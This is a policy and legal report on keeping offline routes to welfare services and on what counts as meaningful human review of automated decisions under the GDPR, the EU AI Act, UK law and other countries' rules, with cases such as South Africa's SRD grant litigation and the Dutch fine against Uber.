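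The government defended the rule in the High Court as quick, simple and useful against fraud. It argued that applicants could borrow a smartphone from friends, relatives or their Chief, and that equipping offices for a less efficient process would be unreasonable. Twala (2025) rejected these arguments in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. He accepted that public money needs safeguards but found no reasonable justification for forcing mainly poor people to apply online when applicants for other grants could get help from staff. Borrowing a phone also doesn't help applicants in places without a network.

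Twala added the words "or at the offices of the Agency" to the regulation. He also struck down the bank and database checks, limited "income" to regular money from work, business or investments, and allowed new evidence on appeal. These other changes matter as much as access to an office, because Mtshali could already submit the form and would still have been refused if a clerk had entered the same answers into the same system for her.

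None of this has taken effect, because the government's appeal suspended the ruling (Daily Maverick, 2026). At the hearing on 25 August 2026, one judge asked why SASSA offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The government's lawyers pointed to self-service kiosks, call centres and community outreach. Jason Brickhill, for the applicants, replied that SASSA had only piloted the kiosks at some offices (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*).

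Brickhill also said that people lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail, which he called a "massive red flag". That failure rate is certainly a sign of a useless appeal process, but it does not measure how many refusals were mistaken, because an appeal that repeats the same check on the same data will usually fail whether or not the refusal was correct.

The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the SRD grant, which about 8 million people receive, until March 2028 and is delaying a permanent replacement until the court rules.

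### Fingerprints and food rations in India

India sells subsidised grain to poor households through licensed ration shops. The state of Jharkhand installed electronic machines in the shops to stop shopkeepers from claiming grain for people who never collected it. Families had to get a number from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, link it to their ration account and scan a finger at each purchase. A family may be unable to complete the scan if years of manual work have worn down the fingerprint, the shop has no signal, or the only linked family member is ill at home.

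India's Aadhaar Act of 2016 allows other identification for people who have not been assigned an Aadhaar number. In October 2017 the central food ministry told states not to refuse rations because of a missing number, a failed scan or a lost connection. Shopkeepers were to check the ration card instead and record the sale in an exception register. Some systems can also send a one-time code to a registered phone, but this does not help families without one.

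The register's weakness is that it depends on the shopkeeper, whom the fingerprint check was meant to control. He can turn a family away and keep their grain, or invent exceptions and sell the grain elsewhere. An agency can reduce both risks by visiting a random sample of households, including some with no recorded purchase that month. If it investigates only shops with many exceptions, it gives honest shopkeepers a reason to refuse people.

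Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, found that corruption fell during the reforms but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. They attribute the harm mainly to how the government managed the transition.

The reforms had two stages with different effects. In the randomised part of the study, as reported in the 2020 version of the paper, fingerprint checks alone did not reduce leakage (grain that never reached the beneficiaries), but they cut benefits by 10% for people who had not already linked an identity number. Leakage fell later, when the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. The state deducted grain that the shop should still have had in stock, and where the shopkeeper no longer had it, families received less.

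In a post on Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues therefore objected to summaries suggesting that the experiment had shown fingerprint checks to reduce leakage. They are right about the first stage. According to activists and researchers cited in The Wire, the most common fraud is a shopkeeper handing over less grain than the family is due. A fingerprint can't show this, because it only proves who came to the shop.

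The government also said it would cancel ration cards with no linked Aadhaar number. In September 2017 an 11-year-old girl, Santoshi Kumari, died in Jharkhand after her family lost its card in this way. Activists said she had starved, while officials blamed malaria. An exception register could not have helped the family, because it covers failed scans by people who still have a card. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend safeguards against exclusion, including an offline fallback.

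### How each channel works and fails

A good telephone service lets an employee confirm the caller's identity with questions, enter the facts, read them back and post a copy. The simplest way it can fail is that nobody answers. People interviewed by Howson and colleagues described calls that rang out or were cut off, and one caller was repeatedly told that an SMS would arrive. Deaf people and those who need an interpreter require another route even when the line works.

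Paper forms suit people who want time to think or a record of what they sent. But each missing answer can require two more letters, one to ask for it and one to supply it. An employee who telephones about a blank field can get the answer in five minutes instead of a fortnight.

At an office, staff can look at documents and notice when someone has misunderstood a question. But the claimant has to travel there and may lose a day's pay. One South African went to an office, found the queue too long and could not afford the fare to return. A kiosk provides a device to use, but this helps very little if the person cannot read the form or has a problem with the answer the kiosk gives.

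Many people rely on a helper, such as a daughter or a charity worker. The agency should record what the helper may do, give the helper a separate login and let the claimant withdraw the authority at any time. Otherwise, helpers use the claimant's password or their own phone, and the codes and decisions go to the helper. In the South African survey, people who had not applied on their own phone were more likely to be refused despite being eligible, to go unpaid after approval and not to appeal. Poverty may explain part of this. People who borrow a Chief's phone, as the government suggested, also reveal their finances to somebody with local power.

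In all these channels, an employee usually types the claimant's details into the same system that online applicants use. This keeps the rules the same for everyone, but it adds a source of error that the claimant cannot see. If an employee types £1,900 instead of £900, the software will apply the rules correctly to the wrong figure and refuse the claim. The claimant should therefore receive a copy of what the employee entered, in a form and language they can use, before the decision takes effect.

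### What equal treatment requires

The same deadline can give people who reply by post less time than people who reply online. If a claimant has 14 days from the date on a letter and the post takes four days each way, they have only six days to find the documents. The period should start on the day the letter probably arrived, and a reply should be treated as made on the day the claimant posted it or telephoned.

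The standard of proof should be the same in every channel, but the form of proof can differ. A person without a scanner might show an original payslip at a counter or let the agency ask the employer. An agency changes the standard if it accepts an unsupported statement by telephone but requires documents online, as HMRC did for some Child Benefit claimants.

The agency should measure waiting times separately for each channel, since a fast online service can keep the overall average low even when other channels are slow. It should count from the claimant's first contact, because a paper form can lie unopened for weeks before anyone enters it into the system.

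Staff in these channels also need the authority to make decisions. An employee who can only enter data has to tell a claimant with an unusual case to wait for somebody else or go online. If the employee can accept an alternative document, correct a record and overrule a wrong refusal, the claimant may need only one conversation. A small agency can seat an experienced caseworker with each group of telephone staff, who can then transfer difficult calls to the caseworker immediately.

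### People missing from the data

Suppose 1,000 people in a town are eligible for a benefit. 900 apply online, and the system wrongly refuses 18 of them. The other 100 cannot apply. An audit of the decisions on eligible applicants will find an error rate of 2%, but 118 eligible people, or 11.8%, do not receive the benefit. The audit cannot find the 100 who could not apply, because the system made no decision about them.

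When training data leaves out people who cannot use the digital service, a model can misjudge their claims. A fraud model trained on online claims may treat a missing email address as suspicious because few online claimants lack one. It may then flag an honest person when staff enter a paper claim with that field blank. The agency can test for this before launch by running old paper and telephone claims through the model.

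The agency can monitor people who have applied if each record includes the channel they used and whether a helper or employee entered the data. It will probably have to sample the smaller channels more heavily, as with any small group. To find people who never applied, it has to look outside its own system, for example by comparing population records with its list of recipients or by sending interviewers to people's homes.

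Surveys can miss people who cannot use the digital service. In the South African survey, only 2.4% of respondents were aged 50 to 59, compared with 12.1% of actual applicants. Howson and colleagues warn that their results may therefore understate digital barriers. Records of abandoned calls are also useful, because if an agency counts only answered calls, cutting staff can make demand appear to fall.

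### When software answers the telephone

Voice agents based on language models now handle some of the calls that staff used to take. The US Social Security Administration extended one to its national telephone line in 2025. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that call numbers were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer calls. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised.

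A voice agent could improve service for people who cannot use a website. It can answer immediately, at any hour and in many languages, and it can fill in a form from an ordinary conversation. Someone who has a basic phone and reads poorly may do better with it than with any earlier channel. It will do worse with callers whose speech it misunderstands, or who do not know which fact matters and need somebody to notice it.

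Equal treatment therefore requires that callers can reach an employee at any point by asking. The employee should receive a summary and a recording of the call so that the caller does not have to start again. If the caller has a poor line or little credit, the agency should call back. The automated agent also needs the same limits as other software, so it should not refuse a claim because the caller failed a voice check.

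Managers may judge these agents by the share of calls that end without a transfer to staff. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 calls and 6,000 (60%) end this way, but 1,500 of those callers ring again within a week about the same problem. The agent has then settled at most 45% of the calls. Some callers will also have given up, and managers can estimate how many only by calling back a random sample.

### Legal duties to keep an offline route

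Some countries let people choose whether to deal with public authorities electronically. Spain's Law 39/2015 gives individuals this choice, although regulations can require certain groups to use electronic channels. Other countries make digital contact the rule and grant exemptions. Danish authorities have sent their letters to a compulsory digital mailbox since 2014, unless a person has obtained an exemption. Exemptions help people with a lasting difficulty more than those with a temporary problem, such as a broken phone.

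In 2022, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the government may require online applications for residence permits, but must support people who struggle with them and provide another route for those who still cannot apply. Under a hardship rule in German tax law, the tax office must waive mandatory electronic filing where it would be unreasonable for financial or personal reasons.

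In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. A blind claimant can rely on this duty, but someone who is poor or unused to computers and not disabled cannot. South Africa's High Court ruled more broadly, relying on the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance. If the appeal court upholds the ruling, poverty will be a reason for keeping the office open to grant applicants.

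A right to use a service offline is of little use without staff to provide it. India's rules already forbid ration shops from turning people away after a failed scan, but a hungry family that is turned away has no quick way to enforce them.

### What closing a channel saves

Digital contact is far cheaper for the organisation than contact in person or by telephone. In 2012 Socitm, an association of British public-sector technology managers, put the average cost of a contact with a council at £8.62 in person, £2.83 by telephone and 15p online. At those rates, moving 100,000 telephone calls online would save £268,000. The figures are old, but the gap is large enough to give an agency good reason to move everyone who can manage it online. Doing so also frees staff to help people who cannot use the digital service.

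The saving is smaller for society than for the agency. Suppose a fifth of those callers cannot manage alone and each needs half an hour with a charity adviser, whose time costs £20 an hour. The charity then spends £200,000, which reduces the overall saving from £268,000 to £68,000, before counting fares, lost pay and benefits that people never receive. None of these costs appear in the agency's accounts. If the agency closes a channel, it should at least pay the charities that take over the work.

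Average costs can also be misleading when fewer people use a channel. An office that costs £200,000 a year and receives 20,000 visitors costs £10 a visit. If most people go online and only 4,000 still visit, each visit costs £50, even though the office costs no more to run. Sharing a building with a library or another agency is often better than closing the office.

In South Africa, the largest cost estimates in the dispute are mostly for paying a larger grant to more people, not for taking applications at offices. The Treasury's lawyer told the appeal court that the ruling could cost from R93 billion a year up to R139 billion in Damons's report, or R109 billion in Roberts's. On office applications, the government's lawyer Herman van Eeden warned of "administrative paralysis" if people had to replace an automated process for 15 million applicants.

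A rough calculation suggests that office applications alone would not cause this. If 5% of the 15 million needed half an hour each with an employee, the work would take 375,000 hours, or about 220 full-time staff for a year. At an assumed R300,000 each, they would cost R66 million, compared with roughly R35.5 billion a year in grants to 8 million people. If 40% came to an office, SASSA would need almost 1,800 staff, costing about 1.5% of the value of the grants. Van Eeden's warning is a stronger objection to the part of the ruling that strikes down the bank and database checks, because staff might then have to assess the income of millions of people by hand.

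## What the law requires of human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people when nobody was meaningfully involved in a decision about them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Having an official approve whatever the software recommends may not satisfy either article.

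### Article 22 of the GDPR

The rule dates back to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). An EU directive extended the idea in 1995, and it has applied as Article 22 of the GDPR since May 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may make such a decision by software alone only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person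 obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards, such as the field on German tax returns for requesting that an official handle the return.

Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to" these decisions, which could mean they have to object first. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in their 2017 guidelines, so an organisation needs one of the three exceptions even if nobody complains. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. Rijo notes that the European Commission has since tried to change this reading.

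The guidelines also state that human involvement must be more than "a token review". Otherwise an organisation could avoid the article by having someone approve automated decisions without considering them.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. But the bank did not know how the score worked, so the applicant could not get an explanation from either.

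In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. A company that supplies scores can therefore fall under Article 22 even if its customer's staff sign every refusal.

The ruling leaves open how much reliance is enough, and the share of cases in which staff follow the score cannot settle this alone.

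A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a person refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A company that considers these a trade secret must submit that claim to an authority or court, which decides what to disclose. In May 2025, according to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

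### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used for benefits, credit scoring and recruitment, whether they decide or only advise. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
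- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before the duties were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some systems in use before those dates also get a grace period.

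The Act also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging would probably not have counted as AI, so Article 14 would not have applied to it. But Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind.

### Why approving everything may satisfy neither

If an official signs 200 recommended refusals a day without opening a file, she has no real influence on the result. Under Article 22, the refusals count as solely automated despite her signature, and they are unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

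The reviewer's signature is no better evidence of oversight under the AI Act. Baum and Laux argue that oversight under the Act requires someone who is prepared and able to intervene effectively, not just someone with a place in the process. If she isn't, it may be hard to say who has broken the law. If the screen shows the evidence and has a working override button, the developer may have complied with Article 14. Her employer has probably breached Article 26 if she lacks training or authority. If she has both but doesn't read the files, the breach is less clear.

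Green objects that oversight rules assume an ability people may not have. The objection applies to both laws, because neither sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Article 22 also gives organisations a reason to exaggerate the reviewer's role, because a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the article and the applicant loses the right to demand human intervention under it.

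### Britain's move from prohibition to permission

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 80* (2025) replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

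Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Other significant decisions may now be solely automated if the organisation provides the safeguards in Article 22C: information about the decision, a chance to comment on it, human intervention on request, and a way to contest it. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant effect, so they can change the scope of these rights without a new Act.

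| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Significant, solely automated decisions | Significant, solely automated decisions | High-risk AI systems, including those that only advise |
| General rule | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards, with strict limits on sensitive data | Developers must make effective oversight possible |
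| Right to a human reviewer | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Yes, on request | No |
| Start date | May 2018 | February 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the regulator, described the change as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Such a right does little for the many people who never use it. The change makes less practical difference to a lender that could already rely on the contract exception, because its customers had to ask for a reviewer under the old law too.

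The change also makes it easier to end human sign-off where reviewers do more harm than good. A British organisation whose model clearly outperforms its staff can automate the decision, offer the safeguards and use the time saved for audits. An EU organisation first has to find an exception that applies, which for a public body usually means persuading the legislature to pass a law.

### The regulator's draft tests

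The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. Under its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person is meaningfully involved if they:

- review the decision at a point when they can still affect the outcome
- are able to influence it
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take account of the relevant data and factors.

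Reviewers should check every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of how they do it. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human review. Neither does spot-checking, because some decisions go out unchecked. Decisions left out of a random audit are still automated, even though such an audit may be the best way to measure the system's errors.

Fixed rules are a difficult case under the draft. The ICO considers that a system makes a "decision" only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. In its example, a shop has chosen in advance which payment cards to accept, and the software applies that choice without making a decision. Kela's automatic rejection of a certain type of bill looks rather similar. Yet the draft also lists refusing a benefit among decisions with a legal effect. If the final version lets agencies treat eligibility rules like the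 card rule, some of the simplest automated refusals could fall outside the safeguards.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which comes before the decision takes effect, from human intervention, which comes afterwards and only on request. The person who intervenes should see the original facts and consider any new evidence. The organisation has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. None of the four safeguards requires it to suspend the decision, so a claimant with no income could wait up to three months with the decision still in force.

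The guidance was still not final in November 2026. ICO's *Technology* lists the consultation as closed and the final version as due in winter 2026, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, calls the guidance "forthcoming". The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

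### Job applicants rejected on a score

On the same day as the draft guidance, the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on automated hiring. Most employers told the regulator that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates. The evidence indicated that in practice these employers were making solely automated decisions, as the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* explains. Managers with many applications concentrated on the highest scores and were unlikely to look at the rest.

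In the report's case study, a tool labels candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review every candidate, but reads only the green applications and some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager submits them.

Suppose 500 people apply, of whom 60 are green, 140 amber and 300 red, and the manager reads half of the amber applications. On this reasoning, the 300 red rejections are solely automated, and so are any rejections among the 70 amber applications she did not read. The employer can offer these candidates the safeguards, or the manager can read the other 370 applications, which would take about 31 hours at five minutes each. Many employers will probably prefer the safeguards, and they may be right to, but then they have to tell rejected candidates that the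 decision was automated and how to challenge it.

The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The survey came from Zinc, a company that sells background checks, so it is only a rough guide.

Official figures for automated decisions are much lower. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10% of large ones. It suggests the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment findings suggest another explanation, that businesses call a system "decision support" when nobody is really checking it. The assessment also reports that 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs,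 but a business that misjudges its own process would give the same answer.

### An official's duty to inquire

British public bodies also have a duty, older than data protection law, to make reasonable inquiries before they decide. In 1976 the newly elected majority on Tameside council, near Manchester, dropped a plan to abolish selective schools, and the education secretary ordered the council to go ahead with it. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock wrote that a minister must ask himself the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

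The same duty applies to an official who signs off a machine's recommendation. If she has to decide whether a claimant lives in Britain, reading a score labelled "probably abroad" may not be a reasonable way to find out. The duty applies whether the software uses AI or a fixed rule, and whether the agency calls the output a decision or a recommendation.

In HMRC's Child Benefit checks, for example, a claimant could argue that HMRC knew travel records did not establish residence and already held the wage records that would have cleared thousands of people. HMRC could reply that it was still inquiring, because it suspended payments to ask claimants for evidence, but this reply is weaker for a family that had already lost its money.

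The Tameside duty of inquiry gives limited protection. Judges let public bodies decide how much inquiry is enough, and intervene only if that decision was unreasonable. The claimant also has to go to court, normally within three months, and the duty does not bind private employers or lenders.

### The United States, Canada and Australia

The US government regulates its agencies' use of AI mainly by giving them instructions. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which told agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI, train the staff who use it and provide suitable human oversight. It also told them to offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, obtain a waiver or stop using the system. The memorandum does not give people whose claims are refused a right to sue. Brookings found that most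 high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

The constitutional right to due process gives Americans stronger protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare payments. Michigan claimants relied on the state constitution's due process clause when they sued over MiDAS, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million.

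California has rules for private companies too, which will apply from January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology falls outside that definition only if a person knows how to interpret its output, considers the output along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test resembles the one in the British draft, but it is binding law.

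Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement when the possible harm is greater. Federal departments give each system an impact level from I, for effects that are small and easy to reverse, to IV, for severe and irreversible ones. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive also covers software that only assists an official, so a department cannot avoid it by calling the output a recommendation. A common weakness remains, because an official can make the final decision without really considering the case.

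Australian courts have had to consider whether a computer can make a decision. In *Pintarich* (2018), the tax office sent a taxpayer a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in settlement of his debt, and he paid it. When the office later demanded more interest, the Federal Court held that the letter was not a binding decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. Many Australian laws avoid this problem by treating a computer's output as the responsible official's decision.

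After Robodebt, the Australian government consulted on a general legal framework for automated decisions. A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes or substantially helps to make. The reform does not entitle people to a human reviewer. Australia is still far from guaranteeing a reviewer with real power. In aged care, for example, officials must sign an algorithm's result.

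### What would prove that involvement was meaningful

Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it complies, so applicants should not have to prove that nobody read their file. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this in the case of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown how qualified they were.

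A reviewer's authority to change a result is the easiest thing to check, because an organisation can produce the written rule that grants it. The organisation should also show what happened to reviewers who used that authority, since the rule is weak evidence if managers discourage overrides, as some did in Poland's job centres. By 2019 the ICO was advising that reviewers must be confident they will not be penalised for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

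Time records can disprove meaningful involvement more easily than they can prove it. If a log shows 400 rejections in 20 minutes, the reviewer spent an average of three seconds on each, and nobody can assess a job application in three seconds. Five minutes per file would be long enough in some cases, but the reviewer may have spent that time on something else.

The ICO's 2019 advice also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition matters because reviewers should agree with the system when it is right. Suppose a reviewer overrides none of 2,000 decisions. If an independent audit finds that 5% were wrong, she missed about 100 errors, and a reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors would have corrected about 60. If only 0.1% were wrong, there were two errors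 to find, and a reviewer with the same 60% catch rate would miss both about 16% of the time, even if she read every file carefully. A court or regulator should therefore compare the override rate with an audited error rate before drawing conclusions.

The best evidence would come from what reviewers do when the system is wrong. An organisation could show that its reviewers caught a reasonable share of planted errors, gave case-specific reasons before seeing the software's answer, or obtained documents the software never had. None of the laws above specifically requires such a test, but an employer with the results would be in a much stronger position than one with only a reviewer's signature.

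### The fine against Uber

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making solely automated decisions and telling drivers too little about them. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it is the second-largest fine under the GDPR. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022.

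Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to inflate a fare. The authority found that the software also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. Blocked drivers immediately lost all income from Uber. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

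Uber disputes this. It told Sterling that it never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it understates how many people the case concerns. Uber has appealed, and courts often reduce or overturn fines of this size.

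The authority found no human involvement, so the case does not establish how much is enough. A company whose staff had clicked "approve" on each suspension would have been harder to fine, and regulators would have needed its logs, training records and override figures to prove a violation. The process was also slow. The French drivers first complained in 2020, and the fine does not compensate them. A Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to seek damages for drivers.
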